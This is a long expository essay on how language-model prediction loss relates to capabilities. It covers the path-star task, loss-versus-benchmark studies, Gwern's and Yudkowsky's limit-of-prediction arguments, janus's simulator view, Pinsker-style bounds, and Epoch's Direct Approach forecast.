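One test uses a map of numbered points, with several paths leading out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the numbers of the central point and of a goal at the end of one path. It must write out the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step requires a choice. An easy way to choose correctly is to trace the path back from the goal to the centre, then write it in reverse.

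In ordinary training, however, the model sees the correct path up to the point it is predicting. To predict the third point, it only has to find the one connection leading outward from the second. The same shortcut works for every point after the first step, and once the model has learned it, predicting those points no longer trains it to trace the path back from the goal. It has to learn the first step from that step alone, which is hard because a method with even one wrong link does no better than guessing, so training gives no signal that the method is nearly right.

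Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different design, on up to 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they found the whole path about as often as they would have by picking one at random, or one time in five when there were five paths. Given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

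The average loss makes this failure look small. Suppose a map has five paths, each answer lists five points including the centre, and a model divides its probability evenly among the five possible first steps. When given the correct earlier points, it predicts 84% of the points correctly, but it completes only 20% of the paths when it has to generate every point itself. Its loss is 2.32 bits at the first step and zero elsewhere, or 0.46 bits per point. If the answers were 100 points long, the loss would be only 0.023 bits per point, but the model would still choose the wrong path four times out of five.

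Changing the training supported the researchers' explanation. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task. Another version removed the shortcut by replacing the correct earlier points with placeholders. This worked on some of the easier maps, but in most cases the models could not even fit the training data. A follow-up study, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), also notes the inconsistent results, but treats the successes as evidence that supplying the correct earlier points causes the problem.

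The task is artificial, and it doesn't show how often the same effect occurs in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that it might occur in novels, since an author may plan a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it on the page. They did not test this. They also cite theoretical work showing that models can learn otherwise unlearnable multi-step tasks if the training text spells out the steps before the answer. A model that could write out the reversed path first would have a much easier task.

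### Why a small drop in loss can matter

Arora and Goyal address the opposite puzzle of how a slight fall in loss can accompany a large improvement in behaviour. Most of the loss is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. By Hoffmann and colleagues' published scaling law, a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would have a loss only 6% lower, at 1.81 nats per token instead of 1.94, but the gap between its loss and the entropy would halve, from 0.25 to 0.12.

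Arora and Goyal link the gap to understanding with Terry Winograd's sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People are certain that "they" means the councilmen. A model that considers both readings equally likely has a loss of one bit when asked who feared violence, and that whole bit counts towards the gap. Arora and Goyal prove that if a model's gap at one place in a text is $\varepsilon$ nats, there is a two-choice question about the next word that it answers wrongly with probability at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. For a gap of 0.02 nats, this bound is 20%. The result applies to the gap at a single place, so a low average gap still allows a high error rate at a few places.

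Their main theory assumes that each piece of text requires a random set of skills, and that a model's loss on simple comprehension questions closely tracks its gap. Under these assumptions, competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion combinations of four, far more than a training corpus could include. A model that could handle even a tenth of them would have to cope with combinations it had never seen.

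This is a good reason not to dismiss small reductions in loss, but it assumes that comprehension errors track the average gap. A skill that very few texts require has little effect on that average.

### Loss and benchmark scores

The best-known evidence that loss tracks skill comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They tested 31 public base models, some specialised in code or mathematics, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured how well each model compressed recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. The models' average scores were nearly linear in their average loss in bits per character, with a correlation of −0.93. Scores were typically about three percentage points from the line.

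The relationship was much weaker when the text did not match the skill, for example when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the loss on web pages. The formula would predict this, since a skill that matters once in 50,000 characters of web text may matter once in 500 characters of a mathematics paper. If lacking the skill adds five bits each time, it would raise the loss by 0.0001 bits per character on the web text and by 0.01 on the paper.

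Huang and colleagues included only well-trained models and short contexts. They also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, because those models' predictions suggested that they had been trained on benchmark questions. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found a logarithmic relationship for code instead of a linear one.

Scores on individual tasks often track loss less regularly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with lower loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or got worse over at least part of the range. The results also depended on which text was used to measure loss. In one comparison on a question-answering task, the ranking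 of models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, reversed when the researchers measured loss on program code instead of web pages.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested whether averaging loss across tokens discards useful information. They trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's scores on 66 tasks from its early scores and its probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard curves based on average loss. The network had the advantage of early scores, but the curves were given the true future loss.

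A fairer comparison is between versions of the network that were all given the early scores. Adding the individual token probabilities improved the forecast on all ten benchmarks with separate results, while adding only the averages made it worse on eight. The individual probabilities distinguish a model that is slightly worse everywhere from one that is much worse in a few places, even when both have the same average loss.

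### Same loss, different skills

Developers who compress a model to save memory often use perplexity to check for damage. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) measured compressed models' perplexity on Wikipedia text and their performance on financial tasks. The compression methods' ranking by perplexity matched their ranking on classification but not on questions with numerical answers. For example, the GPTQ method had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on the numerical questions. With a third method, Wanda, the model kept much more of its classification ability than its numerical ability, which largely collapsed.

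A small loss can hide a missing skill partly because a multiple-choice score, like top-1 accuracy, depends only on which option the model ranks first. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) notes that compression can make every option less likely without changing their order, so perplexity gets worse while the score stays the same. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another.

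Overconfidence can also give the more accurate model a higher loss. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8, while another answers 85% correctly and always gives 0.99. The first has a loss of 0.72 bits per question and the second 1.01. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that choosing the model with the lower perplexity does not always select the more accurate one. The paper also proves that if a compact transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but makes a mistake. The proof does not show that such sequences are common in real text.

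Models that predict equally well can still differ in what they can learn next. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text with known probabilities, so they could tell when a model had practically reached the floor. The models filled in missing words rather than predicting the next one. After the loss stopped falling, further training still improved their performance on classification tasks, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

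These classification scores came from adapting each model to the task or training a simple classifier on its internal representations. The experiment therefore shows that the loss does not determine how useful those representations are. Without further training, two models with identical predictions would still write the same text.

### Which disagreements are real

Huang and colleagues found a straight line and Lourie, Hu and Cho found 39% largely because their methods differed. Huang and colleagues averaged several benchmarks, which hides irregularities in individual tasks. They also excluded weak models whose skills had not yet appeared, which is where sudden jumps are likely. Even when the correlation across many models is strong, a particular model can lack a particular skill.

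Differences in training data explain another apparent conflict. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the training data determines how loss on one kind of text relates to loss on other text and tasks, while model size, vocabulary and even large differences in design usually matter little. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this result and assume that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities. Trends can still reverse between training collections, because the assumption only covers models trained on the same data. It even allows irregular curves, because models with equal loss could have equal scores even if scores don't rise steadily as loss falls.

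*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports the assumption. Its models fell on a single curve of task performance against loss, regardless of their size or how the researchers had stretched the available data. But for harder benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding, the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer instead of whether the model could produce it, so part of the result compares one loss with another.

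The main disagreement is whether average loss is enough to predict a model's skills once the training data is the same. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found that loss correlated poorly with the ability to use long contexts, which seemingly minor design choices affected. The frequency formula suggests a partial explanation. Common skills probably improve together and dominate the average, whereas few tokens depend on text from thousands of words earlier. The equal-loss rule may therefore hold for ordinary benchmarks but fail for rarer skills. Whether code scores follow a straight line or a logarithm is also disputed, but this mainly matters for forecasts beyond the measured range.

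### Skills from later training

The loss-to-skill curves do not apply directly to finished products. Huang and colleagues tested only base models because later training turns a model from a predictor of arbitrary text into one that answers requests. They cite a common view from 2023 that a model acquires its abilities in base training and that later training changes those abilities little. Developers have since put much more effort into training models on selected problems and rewarding correct solutions, so the 2023 view poorly explains recent gains.

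Such training can improve a skill while raising the loss on text. Suppose only one in ten answers posted online to a puzzle is correct. A base model that predicts these posts perfectly gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1. If later training raises this to 0.9, the model becomes nine times as likely to solve the puzzle, but its expected loss on the answer in each original post rises by 2.5 bits.

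Scores can also rise without a general improvement. Huang and colleagues cite a DeepSeek study in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores on multiple-choice tests by more than ten percentage points but did not change scores on TriviaQA, where models must supply the answer themselves. Measuring how much of a product's ability came from later training would require testing the base and finished models on the same tasks, in formats that suit both. Outsiders can't do this for the strongest public models because their base versions haven't been released.

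## Arguments from the limit of perfect prediction

A predictor at the entropy floor would use everything in the preceding text that helps predict the next word, including the arithmetic, the plot and the author's habits. Several influential arguments use this ideal predictor to support conclusions about the models that companies train. Some are meant to show that better prediction keeps requiring more ability, with no ceiling at the human level. Others are meant to show that trained models have, or will come to have, the ideal predictor's properties. Real models remain above the floor by a poorly known amount, and this gap matters much more for some of these conclusions than for others.

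### The pretraining thesis

Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* contains an early version of this argument, the pretraining thesis. One premise is that human writing depends on logic, causality, history and the permanence of objects, so a model has to learn about them to predict text as well as possible. Another is that a model learns the easy patterns first. A model that guesses at random needs eight bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about five, spelling to three or four, and word associations to just under three. At around two bits, the sentences begin to make sense. The remaining errors are ones like predicting that ice cream in a freezer will "melt". Gwern concludes that predicting the last bits takes the deepest understanding, and that a model able to predict every text as well as a person would have to understand what a person understands.

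Gwern compares these last bits to the decisions people make. Nearly everyone handles everyday actions equally well, but one bad decision among millions can send someone to prison. A small improvement in the average can therefore matter a lot if it comes in the rare, difficult cases.

The premise about the order of learning is open to doubt, because the gap that remains at the end includes rare names, old phone numbers and website boilerplate as well as reasoning, and a model can learn those by memorising them. A falling loss does not show which of these a model has learned. Gwern lists this problem among the "reasons for doubt", along with the possibility that the web contains too little text that rewards subtle reasoning, or that current architectures level off at poor performance. Gwern called the thesis "logically impeccable" but too much like a magic trick, since other algorithms also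 solve AI in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. GPT-3's abilities, which nobody could have derived from the information theory, persuaded Gwern that the approach worked in practice.

The conclusion also depends on the words "every text". Several open models now have an average loss on web pages below 0.7 bits per character, the level Gwern attributed to people, though nobody has measured the human figure. An average below 0.7 does not show that a model matches people on every passage, so these models could still lack some human understanding.

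### Harder than being the author

Many people assume that a model trained on human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued against this assumption. The argument has three steps:

1. Training rewards a model for the probability it gives to the actual next token, across all the text on the internet.
2. Some of that text is harder to predict than to write.
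3. A predictor that was only as able as the authors would therefore still have avoidable loss, so the task does not top out at human ability.

The main example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list could pick the primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder for large numbers. Other examples are closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which the researchers could observe but a model has to predict. A writer can spend days on an essay, while a model has only a fixed number of computing steps for each token. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake someone will make takes insight into that person.

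Yudkowsky also imagines someone inventing nonsense words, and a mind that assigns 20% probability to the next one being "mongo". The preceding text mostly does not determine a made-up word, so most of the loss on it belongs to the entropy floor, which even an ideal predictor could not get below. The loss on the prime factors, by contrast, belongs entirely to the gap, because the product determines them. Yudkowsky suggests that the mind may have read the speaker's entire social media history, which amounts to a longer context and could lower the floor.

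One reader objected that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to predict human moves, and would lose badly to a program designed to win. Another answered that text often gives the outcome before the events that led to it. If game records name the winner first, a user can write that White wins and let the model continue from there. This would favour strong moves by White, but also blunders by Black, which are another common reason why White wins. The most ability that prediction can reward therefore depends on the order in which the text presents information. In Yudkowsky's own example, if the list gave the primes first, the model would only have to multiply them.

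The essay also claims that the models' task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking like humans.

### Language models as simulators

The pseudonymous writer janus had drawn a different conclusion from this limit in 2022. If a model's loss on new text kept falling, janus argued, the model would eventually have to predict every pattern that language records, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. Text sampled from a model at the floor would have the same statistics as human text, so a conversation with a fictional physicist would go much as one with a real physicist might.

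On this view, a language model is a simulator, comparable to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student taking a test, but the student's knowledge is not a property of the laws. Similarly, a model could generate characters with any goals and level of competence without having those goals itself. A better predictor would not have to generate smarter characters, since it must also accurately predict what foolish people write.

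janus acknowledged that models might never get that far. Current methods might be unable to learn some of the necessary predictions. It is also possible that the text and the context windows contain too little information to reward general intelligence, in which case a model could reach the entropy floor without having it.

### Replies about models far from the limit

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but he asked how models do their most useful thinking before that point. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about what will happen next. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps of human reasoning. Christiano thought each method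 was better in some ways, since direct prediction can use the many things models have absorbed about news stories that people never put into words. He expected AI to transform the world well before the limit, which makes the balance between the two methods an empirical question.

Another reply in the thread compares the models' task to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in that sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message and moves at random still wins a third of the time, so the difficulty of perfect play doesn't measure how good that player is.

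A third commenter objected to the comparison with being human. Human brains also work to minimise errors in predicting sensory input, and doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. A physicist who helped detect the Higgs boson, for instance, needed a mental model of vast numbers of particle collisions. If the unlimited versions of both tasks are equally hard, their difficulty can't explain how models differ from people. The commenter argued for looking at each system's limited resources and how it uses them. A model with limited resources might predict a writer's systematic errors by imitating the process that causes them, without trying to predict the random ones.

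In the discussion, Yudkowsky defended the narrower claim that being human is not enough to solve the models' task. The commenter accepted that the task does not limit models to human ability, so much of the remaining dispute was about whether the essay's comparison of difficulty was a valid argument for that conclusion.

### Direction and arrival

A later reviewer in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* read the essay as claiming that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. The reviewer also accepted that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular system will reach. Any conclusion about a trained model's properties also depends on the model getting close enough to the limit to share those of a perfect predictor.

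An argument that relies only on the direction of improvement holds for almost any estimate of the gap, because a better predictor exists whether the gap is 0.01 nats or 0.3. Even small models predict web text better than people do, which is direct evidence that human performance is not a ceiling. But training may not find the better predictor, and the improvement may come from memorised facts rather than reasoning. The argument could also fail for a particular kind of text. The range of estimated floors for the 2026 web pages includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss, and if the floor were there, the model could not improve its predictions of those pages.

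Janus infers that a perfect predictor's output would be indistinguishable from human writing, and Gwern that such a model would understand everything a person does. Strictly, both conclusions hold only when the gap between the model's loss and the entropy of text is zero. How far they apply to a real model, with a gap of, say, 0.16 nats per token, depends on both the size of the gap and where in the text it lies.

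### What a small gap guarantees

Pinsker's inequality gives part of the answer. Let $p(A)$ be the true probability that the next token belongs to some set $A$, and $q(A)$ the probability a model gives it. The largest difference between the two, over all possible sets, is the total variation distance, and it obeys

$$\max_A |p(A) - q(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

with the divergence in nats. For a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads and a model that predicts 0.3, the distance is 0.1. The divergence is 0.0257 nats, so the inequality gives a limit of 0.113, which is fairly tight.

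Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, extend this to longer stretches of text. They consider any yes-or-no test that looks at a real passage and the $k$ tokens that follow it, such as a check that every bracket closes. The test's advantage is the difference between how often the model's continuations and the real ones get a "yes", averaged over passages. If the model's average gap is $g$ nats per token, then

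$$\text{advantage} \le \sqrt{\frac{k\,g}{2}}$$

The table applies this to the two estimates of Chinchilla's gap.

| Tokens examined | Limit at a gap of 0.25 nats | Limit at a gap of 0.16 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 28% |
| 4 | 71% | 57% |
| 8 | 100% | 80% |
| 13 | none | none |

From 13 tokens on, the formula gives more than 100% in both columns, so it no longer guarantees anything. To guarantee an advantage of at most 10% over 1,000 tokens, the gap would have to be 0.00002 nats per token, which is 8,000 times smaller than 0.16. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a detector's actual advantage could be much smaller than the values in the table. But a small gap alone is not enough to show that a model can write human-like pages of text.

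#### Rare and unusual text

These limits are averages over typical text, and as with missing skills, a low average can hide large errors on a small share of it. A model with an overall gap of 0.16 nats could still assign equal probability to 50,000 options at one token in a hundred, because this would add at most 0.11 nats to its average. Nobody expects a real model to fail so badly on so much text, but only tests on that text can rule it out.

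The average gap doesn't limit how wrong a model can be on text that people never write. Many prompts are unlike anything in a web collection, as are the passages a model produces after making a mistake.

### How much loss factoring would save

Yudkowsky's list of primes shows how weak the reward for a very difficult skill can be. Suppose one token in a million is a digit that a model could predict only by factoring a large number. Without that skill, the model can do no better than spread its probability over ten digits, for a loss of $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. With it, the loss on the digit is zero. The average loss therefore falls by

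$$10^{-6} \times 2.30 = 0.0000023 \text{ nats per token}$$

The ability to factor would lower the loss by about 0.0015% of a gap of 0.16 nats. By the refitted Chinchilla scaling law, a developer could get the same reduction with about 0.008% more training compute, spread over a larger model and more text. A model 0.16 nats above the floor can therefore be completely unable to factor, and nobody could detect this from its measured loss, because the standard error of the irreducible-loss constant is 13,000 times larger than that reduction.

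Examples of factoring in the text may not help the model learn to factor. Cao and Vempala consider documents that state the prime factors of a random large number. A program that picks the primes first can generate such documents quickly. But if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, then once the numbers are long enough, the distribution of any efficient model that writes from left to right differs from the true one by at least 99% in total variation distance, which is almost the maximum.

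Yudkowsky did not expect models to factor large numbers, and the direction argument does not require it. The example shows that human ability does not limit how well text can be predicted. It also shows that no efficient predictor can reach the entropy floor on such text, if cryptographers are right that factoring is hard. More useful skills, such as anticipating an experiment's result from a description of its method, probably matter more often and may be learnable, so this calculation does not show that learning them would reduce prediction loss as little as learning to factor would.

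### A guarantee that does not depend on the floor

Cao and Vempala also prove a result that supports a form of arrival. Suppose a test of $k$ tokens can tell a model's text from real text with advantage $a$. One can then improve the model by multiplying the probability of each continuation that the test flags as the model's by $e^{-a}$ and rescaling so that the total is one. Doing this in successive blocks of $k$ tokens lowers the loss by at least $a^2/4k$ nats per token.

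Suppose a developer finds the lowest loss possible for a network of one size and then for a slightly larger one, and the improvement is less than that amount. Then no sufficiently simple test with advantage $a$ can exist, because the larger network could have used it to lower the loss further. The developer doesn't need to know the test or the entropy floor to conclude this. For an advantage of 10% over 100 tokens, the amount is 0.000025 nats per token.

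This argument is serious because it applies to finite models with a positive gap. It could help explain why training on single tokens produces coherent paragraphs. However, it assumes that training finds the lowest loss each network could have, which nobody can guarantee in practice. The proof is also for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and allows them a running time that grows as $(k\,2^k)^{k/a^2}$, leaving out constants. For an advantage of 10% over only ten tokens, this number has about 4,000 digits.

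The running time also explains how the theorem can be consistent with factoring being hard. A simple test can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the original number. A model that passes this test has to factor correctly, but it has enough steps that it could do so by trying every possibility.

### How long a model could pass for human

A model's per-token gap above the entropy floor adds up over a long text. If the gap is 0.16 nats per token, the divergence over 1,000 tokens is 160 nats, so a real passage of that length is, on a geometric average, about $10^{69}$ times as likely under the true distribution as under the model's. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used this accumulation in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* to turn scaling laws into a forecast of AI progress. The research group Epoch, for which they wrote the paper, calls the method the Direct Approach.

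They imagine a judge who reads a text token by token and must decide whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows the probabilities that both would give to every token. If the next token has a probability of 0.3 for a person and 0.2 for the model, the odds shift by 3 to 2 in favour of a person. When a person is writing, the logarithm of the odds rises by $g$ per token on average, although single tokens can move it either way. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 10 to 1 therefore needs about

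$$T \approx \frac{\ln 10}{g}$$

tokens, in the version of Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*. At Chinchilla's published gap of 0.25 nats this is about 9 tokens, and at the refitted gap of 0.16 it is 14 or 15. Roughly one verdict in eleven is wrong at these odds, and allowing for that shortens the times to about 8 and 12 tokens.

Human judges do not know the exact probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they learn more slowly from each token than an ideal judge would, by a constant "slowdown" factor. Epoch's staff estimated this factor at about 10 to 290 (15th to 85th percentile). Liu derived a factor of 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time after reading an estimated 30 to 50 tokens. Liu's estimate is rough because the game used several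 chatbots, and Liu compared the players with an ideal judge of GPT-4 whose performance was calculated from a scaling law for base models.

#### From indistinguishable text to a forecast

The forecast rests on the premise that a model nobody can tell from an expert must be at least as competent as the expert. In Barnett and Besiroglu's example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess model from other grandmasters. Most games are shorter than that, so the model probably plays about as well as they do. Epoch's staff guessed that a model would have to pass for human over roughly 3,000 to 140,000 tokens before it could transform the economy. A scaling law then gives the compute needed to bring a model close enough to the entropy floor to do this.

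Liu estimated that, with a slowdown of 10, GPT-4 would pass for human for only about 150 words. Extending this to the length of a scientific paper, about 4,000 words, would take 2 billion times as much compute and cost 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would not be a scaled-up GPT and would need something else, such as better data or a better architecture.

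This figure is extremely sensitive to the scaling law. Liu used the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published. The table shows the same calculation with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, keeping Liu's other assumptions, including that training GPT-4 cost $10 million.

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's gap (nats per token) | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Tokens before a human judge decides | 170 | 280 |
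| Extra compute needed for a 4,000-word paper | 2 billion times | about 8 million times |
| Cost in years of world output | 200 | less than 1 |

Two fits to the same experiments therefore differ by a factor of more than 200 in the cost.

Epoch's interactive version adds forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, its default settings gave a median arrival year of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050, though these figures did not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff. The same analysis also used estimates from the XPT, a forecasting tournament about risks to humanity, as inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance by 2070, but the superforecasters had said 3.75% when asked directly. Either they did not accept the method's assumptions or they had not considered what their inputs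 implied.

#### Objections to the forecast

The calculation treats the irreducible-loss constant $E$ as the entropy of text. If $E$ is 0.05 nats per token above the true entropy, scaling the same design can never bring the gap below 0.05. An ideal judge would then need at most $\ln 10 / 0.05 = 46$ tokens to recognise the model, and a human judge with a slowdown of 10 would need at most 460, so the model could never pass for human over the length of a paper. If $E$ is too low, the true gap is smaller than the formula suggests, and the model would pass for human for longer than calculated.

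A model can also be easy to recognise without lacking any ability. Suppose a model writes as well as any person but always uses British spelling, while half the human writers use American spelling. Each word that differs between the two doubles the odds in favour of the model, so four such words take them to 16 to 1, though the judge has learned nothing about the model's competence. Barnett and Besiroglu make the same point with Go, where a very strong program can play quite unlike a person. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett therefore describes the method as an upper bound on how hard it is to train a model that thinks reliably over long sequences. Liu's 200 years is at most an estimate of the time needed for perfect mimicry, and a scaled-up GPT might write useful papers long before its text became statistically indistinguishable from human writing.

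Even the upper bound has an exception, because passing the test does not guarantee that a model can do everything the human authors can. A model that lacks a skill needed in one paper out of 10,000 could pass for human in nearly all of them.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, noted two further simplifications in the mathematics. The first is that human language is ergodic, meaning that one very long text has the same statistics as the whole collection. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that this is false but consider it a useful approximation. The second is that a judge's confidence is very near the threshold when the judge decides. This is doubtful for a verdict after only 9 or 15 tokens, since one surprising word can push the odds far past 10 to 1.

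### How the arguments had fared by late 2026

The arguments about direction have held up well. Training on human-written text did not cap models at human ability, since they already predict ordinary text better than people do and the best ones outperform experts at some intellectual work. Gwern was also right to expect large gains from further scaling when many researchers doubted it. In the 2020 essay, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would set off a race to build far larger models and combine them with systems that learn from reward and plan across thousands of tasks. The answer in an editor's note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes."

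That combination makes it harder to attribute the models' abilities to prediction alone. A 2024 review of Yudkowsky's essay said that what a model trained only on human text could do was an academic question, because developers had begun to use synthetic data and several kinds of further training. This history also fits Liu's expectation that something beyond a scaled-up GPT would be necessary, although that expectation rested on an unsound cost estimate.

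The arrival arguments have much less support. Models became highly capable while still measurably above the floor, as Christiano expected. Even the largest base models that Cao and colleagues tested also lacked at least one property of the ideal predictor, since their prose drifted towards randomness. Cao and colleagues suggest that this drift is why people still have to suppress unlikely tokens when generating text with large models.

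Besides lowering the loss, a developer could correct the drift by adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how random its continuations are likely to be. Cao and colleagues prove that this correction works without raising the loss. Their procedure is impractical and requires a second model that accurately predicts the randomness of continuations. But it shows that a model could in principle have one of the ideal predictor's properties while its loss remains well above the entropy floor.
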